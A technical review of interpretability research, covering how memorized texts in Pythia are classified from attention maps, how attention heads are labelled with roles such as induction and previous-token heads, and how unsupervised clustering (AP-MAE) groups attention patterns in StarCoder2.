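A text is "guessed" if it follows a template, or if its two halves score at least 0.5 on either ROUGE-L or ROUGE-3, which measure overlap. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both halves contain in the same order, and ROUGE-3 on the three-word runs they share. Every other memorized text is "recalled". The paper attributes this recall to high duplication, but the rule doesn't depend on the number of copies, so this category is also a catch-all.

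Dentan and colleagues conclude that recollection is not a distinct form of memorization, and that texts labeled as recollected belong with the guessed or the recalled texts. One such text is a list of software packages whose names all begin the same way. The original taxonomy classifies it as recollected because it has five copies and matches neither template rule. But its attention map in layer 7 shows the same diagonal lines as that of a templated text.

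### How merging classes raises the score

A classifier can't confuse two classes that the taxonomy has merged, so merging removes errors even if the new class is no more real than the old ones. The correction for chance doesn't account for this. One can estimate the size of the effect without any new training by merging recite and recollect in the confusion matrix that Dentan and colleagues published for the original taxonomy.

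| | Worst F1 |
|---|---|
| Original four classes | 64.7% |
| Recite and recollect merged, same predictions | 81.0% |
| The same, with the merged class in its natural proportions | 84.6% |
| New networks trained on nearly the same three classes | 87.7% |

The third row matters because of how the test items are sampled. In the four-class test, a quarter of the items are recollected texts, which are the hardest to classify. If the researchers drew the merged class at random, only about 14% of it would be recollected texts, or less than 5% of all test items. So about 20 of the 23 points between the first row and the last come from merging and from diluting the hard cases. (The last row moves templated texts with more than five copies into the template class, which makes the comparison slightly inexact.)

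Comparing taxonomies with the same number of classes avoids this problem, but the differences between them are small. The winner scored 89.0%, and the version that uses only the template rule scored 87.7%. However, the simpler version has a higher mean F1, at 90.7% compared with 89.9% for the winner. The original taxonomy also has a higher mean F1 than the best four-class one.

The benchmark happens to include some splits twice under different names, and the differences between their scores give an estimate of its noise. "More than five copies, others" and "at most five copies, others" are the same split, but they scored 80.8% and 80.4%. For Pythia 2.8B alone, the split at 1,000 copies scored 72.3% under one name and 69.4% under the other, a gap of 2.9 points. The winning taxonomy led by only 0.3 points on that model, so there is little reason to prefer the wider "guess" class to the simpler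 template rule.

### Is recollection distinct?

These are the predictions under the original taxonomy, as shares of each true class.

| True class | Predicted not memorized | Predicted recite | Predicted reconstruct | Predicted recollect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not memorized | 84% | 2% | 1% | 13% |
| Recite | 2% | 77% | 4% | 17% |
| Reconstruct | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Recollect | 6% | 9% | 18% | 67% |

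The networks correctly classified two thirds of recollected texts, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. Their most common error was to label these texts as reconstructed, which makes sense if the catch-all category contains many templates that the rules missed. Another entry in the benchmark tests recollection more directly by combining recited and reconstructed texts into one class and keeping recollected texts separate. Its worst F1 is 77.7%, or 67% after correcting for chance.

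So recollection is the least distinct of the original categories, and the networks learned no pattern that identifies it reliably. But they learned something that sets it apart, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is an illusion. Dentan and colleagues' conclusion that duplication triggers no distinct mechanism is also hard to reconcile with their results, since their networks separated texts with more than five copies from rarer ones with a worst F1 of about 80%.

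Using these networks to extend the labels would also give worse results than the balanced test suggests, because recited texts are so common that they would make up most of the errors. With the proportions for Pythia 12B, only about 38% of the memorized texts that the networks labelled "recollect" would belong in that category.

A study that doesn't use classifiers provides better evidence against recollection. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inspected the rarest 6% of the texts in their sample that Pythia 6.9B had memorized. They labeled 54% as templates, 21% as variants of other texts (with different spacing, for instance), 17% as repeating or counting sequences, and 8% as combinations of frequent patterns. In some cases, the model could already produce a text before that text appeared in its training.

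They also inserted new texts into the training data once and continued training. Even at its peak, with small batches of 128 examples, the 6.9B model reproduced only about 12 tokens of such a text, far short of the 32 that count as memorization. This is good evidence that models of this size rarely memorize a text after one exposure. However, recollected texts can have up to five copies, so the experiment doesn't cover the whole category.

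### What a high score can mean

A classifier may separate two classes of attention maps only because the texts look different. Line breaks, for example, show up as vertical bars, which could help a network tell web code from prose. The best four-class taxonomy has a class for source code, but its score does not show that being source code is a mechanism of memorization.

The definition of the "guess" class relies on overlap between the two halves of a text, and overlapping passages attend to each other and produce diagonal lines. The classifier may therefore be detecting the overlap that defines the class, much as the classifier for robot-control features was partly relearning its annotators' rule. If so, the classifier's results would tell us little about whether Pythia uses the overlap to produce the second half.

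Dentan and colleagues did not run two controls. The simpler one would be to train the same networks on a table that marks only which tokens in a text are identical. If the networks still scored close to 89%, Pythia's attention would add almost nothing. The stricter one could use the method of Huang, Yang and Potts, who trained pairs of models that differ only in whether certain texts were in the training data. Because both models would be given the same texts, a classifier that could tell their attention maps apart would have to rely on memorization.

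### What a low score can miss

The networks don't receive each head's attention weights separately. Suppose one head out of 40 gives a weight of 0.8 to some earlier token, and the other 39 give it 0.02. The average is 0.04, only slightly above the 0.02 it would be without that head. Taking the maximum preserves the 0.8, but if another head always gives the same token 0.9, the maximum is 0.9 whether or not the first head responds. Either method could therefore remove the evidence of a mechanism that involves only a few heads from the classifier's input.

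The difference may also lie outside attention. Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the feed-forward layers. Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia 1B learns recited and recollected texts differently, in a way that attention maps may not show. They measured how closely the weight update caused by a text matches the direction that improves the model's prediction of it, with 1 being a perfect match. The average was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited texts, around 0.25 for recollected ones, and about 0.18 for texts the model didn't memorize. Updates from the rest of the training data tended to undo the memorization of recited texts but were roughly neutral for recollected ones. This could explain why recited texts need many copies to be memorized and recollected ones don't. With only 32 texts per class, though, the result could also reflect differences in subject matter.

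A third possibility is that one label per text is too coarse. Huang, Yang and Potts replaced the model's internal state at tokens in the prompt with its state from an unrelated text, and checked which later memorized tokens changed. Only some did, and the model apparently produced the others from its ordinary knowledge of language. If a single text mixes recall and guessing, a classifier that must give it one label will make mistakes even if both mechanisms are real.

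### One ranking repeated on three models

Dentan and colleagues report 144,000 test predictions per class, but these come from only 6,000 test items, 2,000 for each of three models. Eight networks classified every item at three points in their training. The predictions are far from independent, because the networks will often misclassify the same items. For a recall near 90%, treating all 144,000 as independent would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.15 points. With 6,000 items the margin is about 0.8 points, and with the 2,000 for a single model it is 1.3 points, as large as the winning taxonomy's overall lead.

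The same taxonomy ranked first for all three models, which the researchers take as confirmation that its classes capture mechanisms that persist across scales. But they repeated the ranking with new classifiers trained for each model, and never tested a classifier on another model's maps. The classifiers for Pythia 2.8B and 12B could therefore be using quite different patterns. Such a test would need some adjustment for the 12B model, because the classifier has one input channel per layer. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B both have 32 layers, so a classifier trained on one could be run on the other unchanged.

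The three models also come from the same family and were trained on the same data, which makes agreement between them less surprising. Even so, each model had a different best four-class taxonomy.

### Finding the layers behind each class

To find out where in Pythia the classes differ, Dentan and colleagues examined what their networks respond to:

1. For each text and each class, they compute how much a small increase in each attention weight would raise the classifier's score for that class. They use guided backpropagation, which discards negative influences at every layer of the classifier.
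2. They subtract the average result for the wrong classes from the result for the right one, which removes positions that matter equally to all classes.
3. They set negative values to zero and divide by the largest value.
4. They multiply by the attention weights themselves, take the maximum over heads, and average over texts and networks.

For guessed texts in Pythia 12B, the result peaks at layer 6, with diagonal segments that link the second half of the text to matching parts of the first. For recalled texts, it peaks in the last layer, just below the main diagonal, where tokens attend to the few tokens before them. Texts that the model hasn't memorized stand out in the middle layers.

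This could reconcile two earlier findings. One group had linked memorization to an attention head in the lower layers, and another had reduced memorization by deactivating attention in the highest layers. Dentan and colleagues suggest that the first group was mostly seeing guessed texts, and note that 54% of that group's samples were code.

The method's first step, guided backpropagation, has a known weakness. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes, as it should if it reflects what the network has learned. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), guided backpropagation fails this check for image classifiers and is essentially an edge detector. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) repeated the check and found that the results do depend on the weights,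 but acknowledges that guided backpropagation distinguishes poorly between classes. This poor distinction matters more here because the method subtracts the results for different classes. If they are nearly identical, mostly noise remains, and dividing by the largest value magnifies it. Running the procedure on untrained classifiers would show how serious this is.

Even a perfect explanation of the classifier would only show which layers help it tell the classes apart, and Pythia might use other layers to produce the memorized text. Eichin and colleagues found that the lower layers are the most involved in memorization, although they had excluded code and templates, which should leave mostly recalled texts. Both results could be true if the lower layers store a text and the upper layers help to complete it, but neither study tests this.

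Dentan and colleagues call their localization indirect and suggest ablating attention separately for each form of memorization. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) has a suitable design for this, removing attention heads from Pythia models and GPT-2 XL and counting how many memorized texts each model still reproduces, with 20,000 such texts for each Pythia model. It also measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, since a badly damaged model could not reproduce any memorized text. Counting guessed and recalled texts separately would show whether removing heads around layer 6 mainly affects guessed texts and removing heads in the last layers mainly affects recalled ones.

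## Attention-head roles across datasets and models

Dentan and colleagues combined all the heads of a layer into one map, which can hide what any single head does. Many researchers who study language models newer than BERT label each head separately, with a role named after the token the head attends to. They compute a score for each head, such as its average attention to the previous token, and give the label to every head whose score passes a threshold. They rarely train a classifier. Researchers still choose the roles and the threshold, but they don't have to label any heads by hand, and anyone can apply the same rule to another transformer.

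### Scoring a head for a role

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes three common attention-head roles in GPT-2 small. It examines how the model completes sentences such as "Ann and Ben met and then Ben gave the keys to". The answer should be "Ann", so it helps the model to detect that "Ben" has appeared twice. Heads with different roles attend from the second "Ben" to different tokens.

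| Role | Token attended to from the second "Ben" |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head | "then", the token just before it |
| Duplicate-token head | The first "Ben" |
| Induction head | "met", the token after the first "Ben" |

Induction heads allow a model to continue repeated text. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, two heads in different layers can together predict B:

1. At B, a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds the information that the token before was A.
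2. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry the information "preceded by A", so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B into its output, which makes B more likely as the next token.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained a small transformer on a task that requires this kind of copying. First-layer heads became previous-token heads and second-layer heads became induction heads, both at about the training step where the error dropped.

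The induction score is the average weight a head gives to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current token. Let R be the set of positions whose token has appeared before, and let p(i) be the position of the most recent earlier occurrence of token i. Then

induction score = (1/|R|) Σ α_i,p(i)+1, summed over all i in R

Replacing p(i) + 1 with p(i) gives a duplicate-token score, and replacing it with i − 1 gives a previous-token score. Here are invented weights for one head on the sequence "fox lamp tin fox lamp tin". Each row is a token in the second half, and the weights that count towards the induction score are in bold.

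| Attending token | fox (1) | lamp (2) | tin (3) | fox (4) | lamp (5) | tin (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox (4) | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.15 | 0.05 | – | – |
| lamp (5) | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.20 | 0.05 | – |
| tin (6) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The induction score is (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.60. On the same three rows, the previous-token score is 0.18 and the duplicate-token score is 0.10, so "induction" is the obvious label.

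A sequence this short is a poor test, though. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens would have an induction score of 0.21, and a head that always attends two tokens back would have a perfect score of 1. Longer sequences with varying distances between the repeats avoid both problems.

The threshold is also a choice. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) scores heads by how selectively they attend to the previous token. In Pythia 1B, 13 heads pass a threshold of 50 and eight pass a threshold of 100. The two highest scores are about 98 million and 1.1 million, and the third is 770, so the widest gap in the scores is far above both thresholds.

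### Replacing a head's attention with its label

A score describes where a head attends, but not whether this affects the model's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research that tests this directly in two-layer attention-only models. Scherlis measured how much of the damage from ablating a head could be avoided by instead replacing its attention with an idealised pattern based on its label.

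Attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss for the previous-token head, so the label "previous-token" described that head's attention almost completely. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%. Adding matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about a quarter of the head's contribution unexplained.

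*Interpretability in the Wild* also used evidence beyond attention patterns. It first looked for earlier heads that the induction heads' keys depend on and found two with significant effects, then checked that these two attend mainly to the previous token. This is better evidence for a role than a high score alone, because the heads were chosen for their effect on another part of the network.

### Statistical tests and several roles per head

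A head can score highly for more than one role. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) designed a method for BERT that allows this. They objected that earlier studies each used a different rule. In one study, a head counted as local if its highest weight fell on a neighbouring token at least 90% of the time, but as syntactic if it beat a simple baseline by 10%. Kovaleva and colleagues used an image classifier to recognise shapes such as diagonals.

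For each role, Pande and colleagues define a "sieve", the set of tokens to which a head with that role should attend. The sieve for a local head, for example, could contain the tokens up to two places away. If a head gives a share a of its attention to a sieve that contains |S| of the input's |I| tokens, the sieve bias score is

β = a / (|S| / |I|)

A head that gives 40% of its attention to five of 100 tokens scores 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. A head that attends evenly to all tokens scores 1 for every role.

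The score corrects for the size of the sieve, but a single threshold is still stricter for some roles than for others. The highest possible score is |I| / |S|, which is 20 for the five-token sieve. For the block role, in which tokens attend to their own sentence, the sieve may contain half the input, which limits the score to 2. With a threshold of 3, no head could qualify as a block head on such inputs.

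Pande and colleagues give a head a role if its mean score over many inputs is significantly above the threshold in a one-tailed test at the 5% level. They test each role separately, so a head can have several roles or none. Allowing several roles suits language well. For example, an adjective usually stands next to its noun, so a head that links the two is both local and syntactic.

They added the test because scores vary widely between sentences, and a few extreme ones can lift an average above the threshold. But the test only protects against chance results from a small sample. Suppose a head scores 2 on 90% of sentences and 14 on the other 10%, for a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 3.6. With 100 sentences and a threshold of 3, the result is far from significant (z = 0.56). With 10,000 sentences it is highly significant (z = 5.6), and the head gets the role even though it scores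 below the threshold on 90% of sentences. Reporting the share of inputs on which a head plays a role would be more informative than a yes or no.

### What heads do on ordinary text

Role scores often come from artificial sequences or a single task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic for examining a head on a broad sample of text, and applies it to several heads of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool shows the texts on which a head is most active. It also breaks each attention weight down into pairs of features, one from the attending token and one from the token it attends to.

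One of these heads was already known from earlier research, which had found that it helps to compute the width of a line of text by counting characters since the last line break. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it does three things:

- It attends from a line break to an earlier line break, which is the known behaviour.
- It connects the two parts of a year. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
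- It connects the parts of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

To check that these were different behaviours of the head and not just different-looking tokens, they took the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They reduced each set to the few directions in which it varies most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. They treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, not proof, because a difference in the queries need not affect the attention weight. A firmer test, which they have not done, would split the head into three heads that together reproduce its output.

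Labels for the individual behaviours can also be wrong. The examples and the feature analysis both suggested that the head connects the parts of all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. Someone labelling the head from examples would almost certainly have missed this cut-off.

A previous-token score would also be misleading for this head. In "1776" and "interpretability", it attends to the token just before. Its score would rise with the number of years and long words in the sample, and with enough of them it could be mistaken for a previous-token head. On a sample of computer code with many short lines, it might look like a head for line breaks only.

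#### Looser forms of induction

The induction score counts only exact repeats of a token, so it misses heads that match on something else. In one poem, a head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This attention doesn't raise the score because "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The feature analysis suggests that the head matches the vowel sound at the end of a line and then copies the line break, as an induction head would after an exact repeat. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle".

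Induction heads in the middle layers tend to match more loosely than those in early layers, which often copy literally, so a threshold on the induction score will undercount induction especially in the middle layers. This error would affect any comparison of layers and any classifier trained on labels from the score.

#### A rule that works on constructed sentences

Another head seemed to connect places, people and teams, but Luger and colleagues couldn't find a rule from the examples. They then wrote their own sentences and noticed that the head attends to the item that doesn't belong. To test this, they generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as being in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance.

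The head's weights fit this rule. The query for a country has an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys for its own cities and 0.01 with the keys for foreign cities. Before the head's weights transform them, a country and its own cities have a slightly positive similarity (0.17), so the weights turn a positive similarity into a negative one.

On ordinary text, the rule was much harder to recognise. Some of the head's top examples weren't about places, and others contained places from a single region with no odd one out. In one confusing example, a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in "a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Attention maps and tokens alone would not have revealed this, so a classifier that sees only those could not learn it.

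Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. The rule explains why Zambia gets so little attention, but not why Ivory Coast gets three times as much as the typical foreign country. Because these experiments change the text and measure the head's attention, they give causal evidence about what the head responds to, but not about how it affects the model's answers.

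Like a classifier's score on a clean test set, the 98% shows that the rule holds where it clearly applies, but not how much of the head's activity on ordinary text the rule covers.

### One label per head

The line-width head has three behaviours. Another head may have only one, which is broader than its original label. Earlier research had described this head as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of its top examples on ordinary text were such questions. Luger and colleagues found that it also helps with sentiment classification and dialogue, and that its activations form a single cloud with no clusters. Their best guess is that it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention. They aren't sure, because they have no description precise enough to test on every example.

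A head can do several unrelated things because it writes a vector with many dimensions. It can put different behaviours in different directions, which later layers can distinguish. A neuron always writes in one direction, so later layers need the outputs of other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. Researchers chose to give each head a single label, but the way heads work doesn't require this.

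Giving each head at most one role discards information even in well-studied models. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) do this for GPT-2 small in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They ranked all 144 heads by induction score and labelled the top ten as induction heads, except those that already had another role. They count 15 pairs of induction heads, which suggests that only six heads have the label, so at least four of the top ten must have a different one. They name one of these, head 7 in layer 10, and acknowledge that one role per head is a simplification.

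Two heads can also correctly share a label but differ in ways the label doesn't show. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) examined a two-layer model with two induction heads. The heads specialised in different kinds of data, and one developed several thousand training steps later than the other.

Giving the line-width head multiple labels would help. So would labelling single instances of attention, such as the link from "776" to "1", and reporting how often each type occurs. Neither approach would help much with the answer-selection head, because the researchers don't have a clear description of even one of its behaviours.

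### Two definitions of induction

The same role name can also refer to different measurements. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied five Pythia models on a copying task. Each input contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model should then predict the target. The paper assigned roles to heads based on their average attention from the last word of the input to certain positions.

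| Role | Position attended to | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word just before | 0.20 |
| Sink | The marker at the start of the text | 0.30 |
| Induction | The earlier occurrence of the last word | 0.15 |

To compare roles, they divide each score by its threshold. A head gets a role if its score passes the threshold and this ratio is at least 1.5 times the next highest. If no role meets both conditions, the head is "diffuse" when its attention is spread widely (an entropy of at least 3 bits). A head with more concentrated attention gets the highest-scoring role if that score passes its threshold, and is otherwise diffuse too.

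As the paper acknowledges, the "induction" score here measures the duplicate-token pattern. An induction head in the usual sense attends to the word after the earlier occurrence, which in this task is the target. Under the rules above, "diffuse" is a catch-all class that can include very focused heads. Such an induction head would count as "diffuse" even if it gave 90% of its attention to the target, because the scheme doesn't measure attention to that position.

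Bayat Makou and colleagues report that switching to the usual definition leaves 86.9% of the labels unchanged. This figure is almost no evidence of whether the two definitions agree on induction heads, because such heads are rare under both. The published shares imply that about 27 of the 1,088 heads have the "induction" label, while 100 heads give at least 0.15 of their attention to the target. Even if these two groups shared no heads, 88% of the labels would be unchanged as long as all other heads kept theirs.

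The table shows the shares under the paper's own labels, with the number of heads calculated from them in brackets.

| Model | Heads | Sink | Diffuse | Previous-token | "Induction" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 22.9% (11) | 6.2% (3) |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 56.9% | 25.7% | 13.9% (20) | 3.5% (5) |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 62.8% | 28.9% | 6.2% (24) | 2.1% (8) |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 56.2% | 32.0% | 8.6% (11) | 3.1% (4) |
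| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 67.2% | 26.6% | 4.4% (17) | 1.8% (7) |

The smallest model has 11 previous-token heads and the largest has 17, but the share of heads with this role is five times as high in the smallest model. Larger models seem to need only slightly more previous-token heads, and most of their additional heads are sinks. Percentages alone could therefore give the false impression that the role becomes less important as models grow.

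The labels of individual heads are fairly unstable. When the researchers repeated the procedure with new random words, 77% to 87% of heads kept their role. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels. The roles were similar for rare and common words, but every input had the same artificial layout, so this doesn't show that a head would have the same role on ordinary text.

Conclusions about whole groups of heads were more robust, and an intervention supports them. The researchers replaced the signal on each connection between two components with the signal from a corrupted input, and removed the connection if the output barely changed. They did this separately for four ranges of word frequency and a natural mix. Previous-token heads were overrepresented among the heads whose connections survived in all five conditions. This was true in all 25 combinations of model and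 threshold setting, and significant in 20. Induction heads, by the usual definition, were also overrepresented in every model except the smallest. In the 1.4B model, all 25 of them had connections that survived in all five conditions.

Heads with these labels therefore tend to be necessary for the copying task. A separate experiment swapped the models' internal states between inputs with rare and common words. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. This is causal evidence that the models represent rare and common words in the same format, but it doesn't test any head's label.

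### The same roles in other models

A rule for assigning roles will usually find some heads for each role in any model, so finding the same roles in different models is weak evidence that the models share mechanisms. The heads with a given role may also be in different layers in each model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found eight or nine previous-token heads in each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. It reports that these heads are mostly in the first four layers, but the strongest one is in layer 3 in Pythia, layer 8 in OLMoE and layer 11 in OLMo.

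Yamagiwa and colleagues go a step further by comparing weights. They use the roles from *Interpretability in the Wild* for GPT-2 small, and roles from another earlier study for BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Each head's query, key, value and output weights span a subspace of the model's activation space. The researchers measure the overlap of two subspaces with the projection kernel,

PK = Σ cos² θ_i

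where the θ_i are the angles between the subspaces, taken one direction at a time. In GPT-2 small, PK ranges from 0 for subspaces at right angles to 64 for identical ones.

If heads with the same role work in similar ways, their subspaces should overlap more than those of other heads. They did in all three models. The probability that a random pair with the same role had a higher PK, the measure of overlap, than a random pair without a shared role was 81% in GPT-2 small, 87% in BLOOM and 78% in Qwen. Roles assigned from behaviour on text therefore reflect something in the weights of three quite different models. But PK could not be used to assign roles, because pairs with the same role are so rare that most pairs with a high overlap don't share one. The area under the precision-recall curve was below 0.05 in all three models.

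The study also compares heads only within each model, so it doesn't show that an induction head in BLOOM resembles one in GPT-2. It doesn't intervene on any head. Even for GPT-2 small, the lists of heads differ slightly between studies. Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced one of the duplicate-token heads named in *Interpretability in the Wild* with one that scored higher in their replication.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, label heads without thresholds. For each position in a text, they find the token that contributes most to a head's output, measured as its attention weight times the length of its value vector. They label the head by a majority or plurality vote, first over positions and then over texts. A head is a "Retriever" if the current token wins, a "Mixer" if the first token (the attention sink) wins, and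 "Reset" otherwise. A very small lead can decide a head's label, because a token type can win with 34% of positions if the others have 33% each.

In five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, Retriever heads were always the smallest class, at 6% to 17% of heads. The largest class varied between models, even within the Gemma family. It was Mixer in LLaMA-3.2-1B (about 60%) and Gemma-7B (51%), and Reset in LLaMA-2-7B (69% to 73%), Mistral-7B (53%) and Gemma-2B (50% to 53%).

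The shares changed by less than 5 points between two collections of text, and Mudarisov and colleagues describe the labels as stable across them. As with GPT-4o's labels for SAE features, similar totals don't show that each head keeps its label. Measuring the share of heads that do would show how stable the labels are.

The researchers also tested the labels by removing heads and measuring how much worse the model predicted the next token. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing heads in an order based on the three classes worked best when most heads remained, but simpler rules could do better when few did. In Mistral-7B, even random removal was sometimes as good or better. The class-based order also used the measured damage from ablating each head, both to rank the classes and to rank heads within them, so its successes are only partly due to the labels. A class average can also reveal little about an individual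 head. In Gemma-7B, one head in the first layer was so important that the researchers had to exclude it from removal.

*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* labels heads in image models by how they relate to each other and to a task. Expert heads respond to the parts of an image that matter for the task, and collaborative heads cover complementary parts of an object. Redundant heads duplicate other heads, and interfering heads respond to irrelevant background.

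The study removed interfering heads from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background often suggests the wrong kind of bird. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 49.9% when random heads were removed. Average accuracy rose from 76.6% to 83.3%, while removing random heads left it almost unchanged. The heads labelled as interfering clearly harm performance on this task, although a head that responds to background could be useful for recognising landscapes.

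The study then extends the taxonomy to two other vision transformers, DeiT and Swin. For these models, it gives example images for each role and a written description of each head, but doesn't measure what happens when heads are removed. Many descriptions are vague. For instance, one DeiT head is "selective towards overall scene ambience", and several ViT-B/16 heads have nearly the same description about vibrant, contrasting colours. Such descriptions cannot show whether a head is redundant or interfering, because those roles depend on what the other heads do and on the task. The researchers say only that similar tendencies may exist in these models, and the examples support no stronger claim. Repeating the Waterbirds experiment on DeiT and Swin would test this directly.

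## Learning attention patterns and circuits without human labels

The taxonomies so far, from BERT's five shapes to head roles such as induction, begin with categories that people define. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* instead trains a network on unlabeled attention maps, uses software to group similar maps, and only then has people look at the groups. The network, called AP-MAE (attention pattern masked autoencoder), is a vision transformer that learns to fill in hidden parts of a map.

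### Filling in hidden parts of a map

The attention maps come from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters. Researchers at Delft University of Technology took Java files that weren't in the models' training data, hid a span of three to ten tokens in each, and had the models fill it in. They cut every input to 256 tokens, so each map has 256 × 256 weights.

AP-MAE divides each attention map into 64 square patches of 32 × 32 weights. Tokens in these models can't attend to later tokens, so the 28 patches entirely above the diagonal are empty, and AP-MAE leaves them out. It hides half of the other 36. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, and a smaller decoder predicts the hidden weights. To predict them well, AP-MAE has to learn regularities, for instance that a vertical stripe usually continues into the patch below.

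Before training, the researchers take the natural logarithm of the weights, because a few tokens receive most of the attention and would otherwise dominate the error. Suppose AP-MAE predicts 0.8 where the true weight is 0.9, and 0.001 where it is 0.01. The squared errors are 0.01 and 0.00008, so training would mostly correct the first prediction, even though the second is wrong by a factor of ten. After taking logarithms, the squared errors are 0.014 and 5.3. An identical network trained on the raw weights filled the hidden patches with corrupted patterns. With logarithms, though, a tenfold difference between two negligible weights counts as much as one between 0.09 and 0.9, even though the difference between negligible weights hardly changes the head's output.

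Training AP-MAE on 72 million maps took under 100 GPU hours. The researchers trained a separate version for each StarCoder2 model and tested every version on maps from all three models. The table gives the average loss in thousandths, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| AP-MAE trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 7.07 (2.12) | 7.78 (2.05) | 9.53 (2.76) |
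| StarCoder2 7B | 7.55 (2.05) | 7.17 (2.12) | 9.29 (2.66) |
| StarCoder2 15B | 9.57 (3.35) | 10.05 (3.79) | 7.59 (2.42) |

Using one model's AP-MAE on another raises the loss by only 7% to 9% between the 3B and 7B models, but by 22% to 40% when the 15B model is involved. The researchers call the increase minor because the losses are often within one standard deviation of each other. But the standard deviation measures how much individual losses vary, and with many maps, a difference between averages can be real even if it is much smaller than that. The table also lacks a reference point, such as the loss from always predicting the average map, so it's hard to tell how good a loss of 10 is.

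As in the memorization study, all three models belong to one family. Even a low reconstruction loss on an unrelated model would show only that its attention maps resemble those AP-MAE was trained on. A vertical stripe could mark an attention sink in one model and a search for rare words in another, and AP-MAE might reconstruct both equally well.

### Grouping the maps and naming the groups

For the clustering, the researchers used nine kinds of code completion (such as identifiers, numbers and closing brackets), random spans of code, and inputs made of random tokens. They ran 10,000 inputs of each kind through the models, then processed the maps in three steps:

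1. AP-MAE's encoder summarises each map as a vector of 512 numbers.
2. An algorithm called UMAP compresses this vector to eight numbers while trying to keep similar maps close together.
3. Another algorithm, HDBSCAN, looks for dense regions among the compressed vectors and makes each one a cluster. Nobody has to choose the number of clusters in advance.

The 15B model alone produced 211 million maps, too many to cluster at once, so the researchers ran the last two steps separately for each head. Cluster 4 of one head therefore has no connection with cluster 4 of another, and the 15B model has up to 1,920 small taxonomies. To estimate how common a pattern is across the whole model, as Kovaleva and colleagues did for BERT, someone would first have to match clusters between heads.

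Clustering whole heads avoids this problem within a model but not between models. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of how protein language models detect repeats, uses k-means to sort heads from ESM-3 and ESM-C into three clusters, a number that must be set in advance. Cluster 1 contains seven heads in ESM-3 and 12 in ESM-C. The cluster numbering is arbitrary, so people have to inspect both groups to find out whether they are alike.

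The Delft team interpreted five example clusters by looking at their maps. One had a strong diagonal with fainter bands beside it, which reminded them of an induction head. Two had vertical stripes, which earlier work had linked to rare words or single letters. The other two had square structures that the team hadn't seen described before. These squares didn't appear when the input was random tokens, so the team suggests they may indicate meaningful computation. The two square patterns look alike but differ in scale, and AP-MAE put them in separate clusters because it compares whole images.

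Looking at attention maps isn't enough to name a cluster. For example, an induction head and a head that always attends a few tokens back can both produce a diagonal, so a person can't tell them apart without seeing the tokens. To name a cluster properly, an annotator would have to read the code behind the maps, describe what the attended tokens have in common, test that description on new maps, and find the clusters in other heads that deserve the same name. If each head of the 15B model had five clusters, there would be 9,600 to name. At one minute per cluster, that would take one annotator 160 hours, so much of the human work remains after clustering.

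### Predicting mistakes and removing heads

Clusters can be useful even without names. A classifier made of decision trees predicted whether StarCoder2's completions were correct, using only the cluster each head's attention map fell into. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 55% to 60% for identifiers, strings and true/false values, about the same as for random spans. Its highest accuracy was just over 70%, for end-of-line completions by the 15B model.

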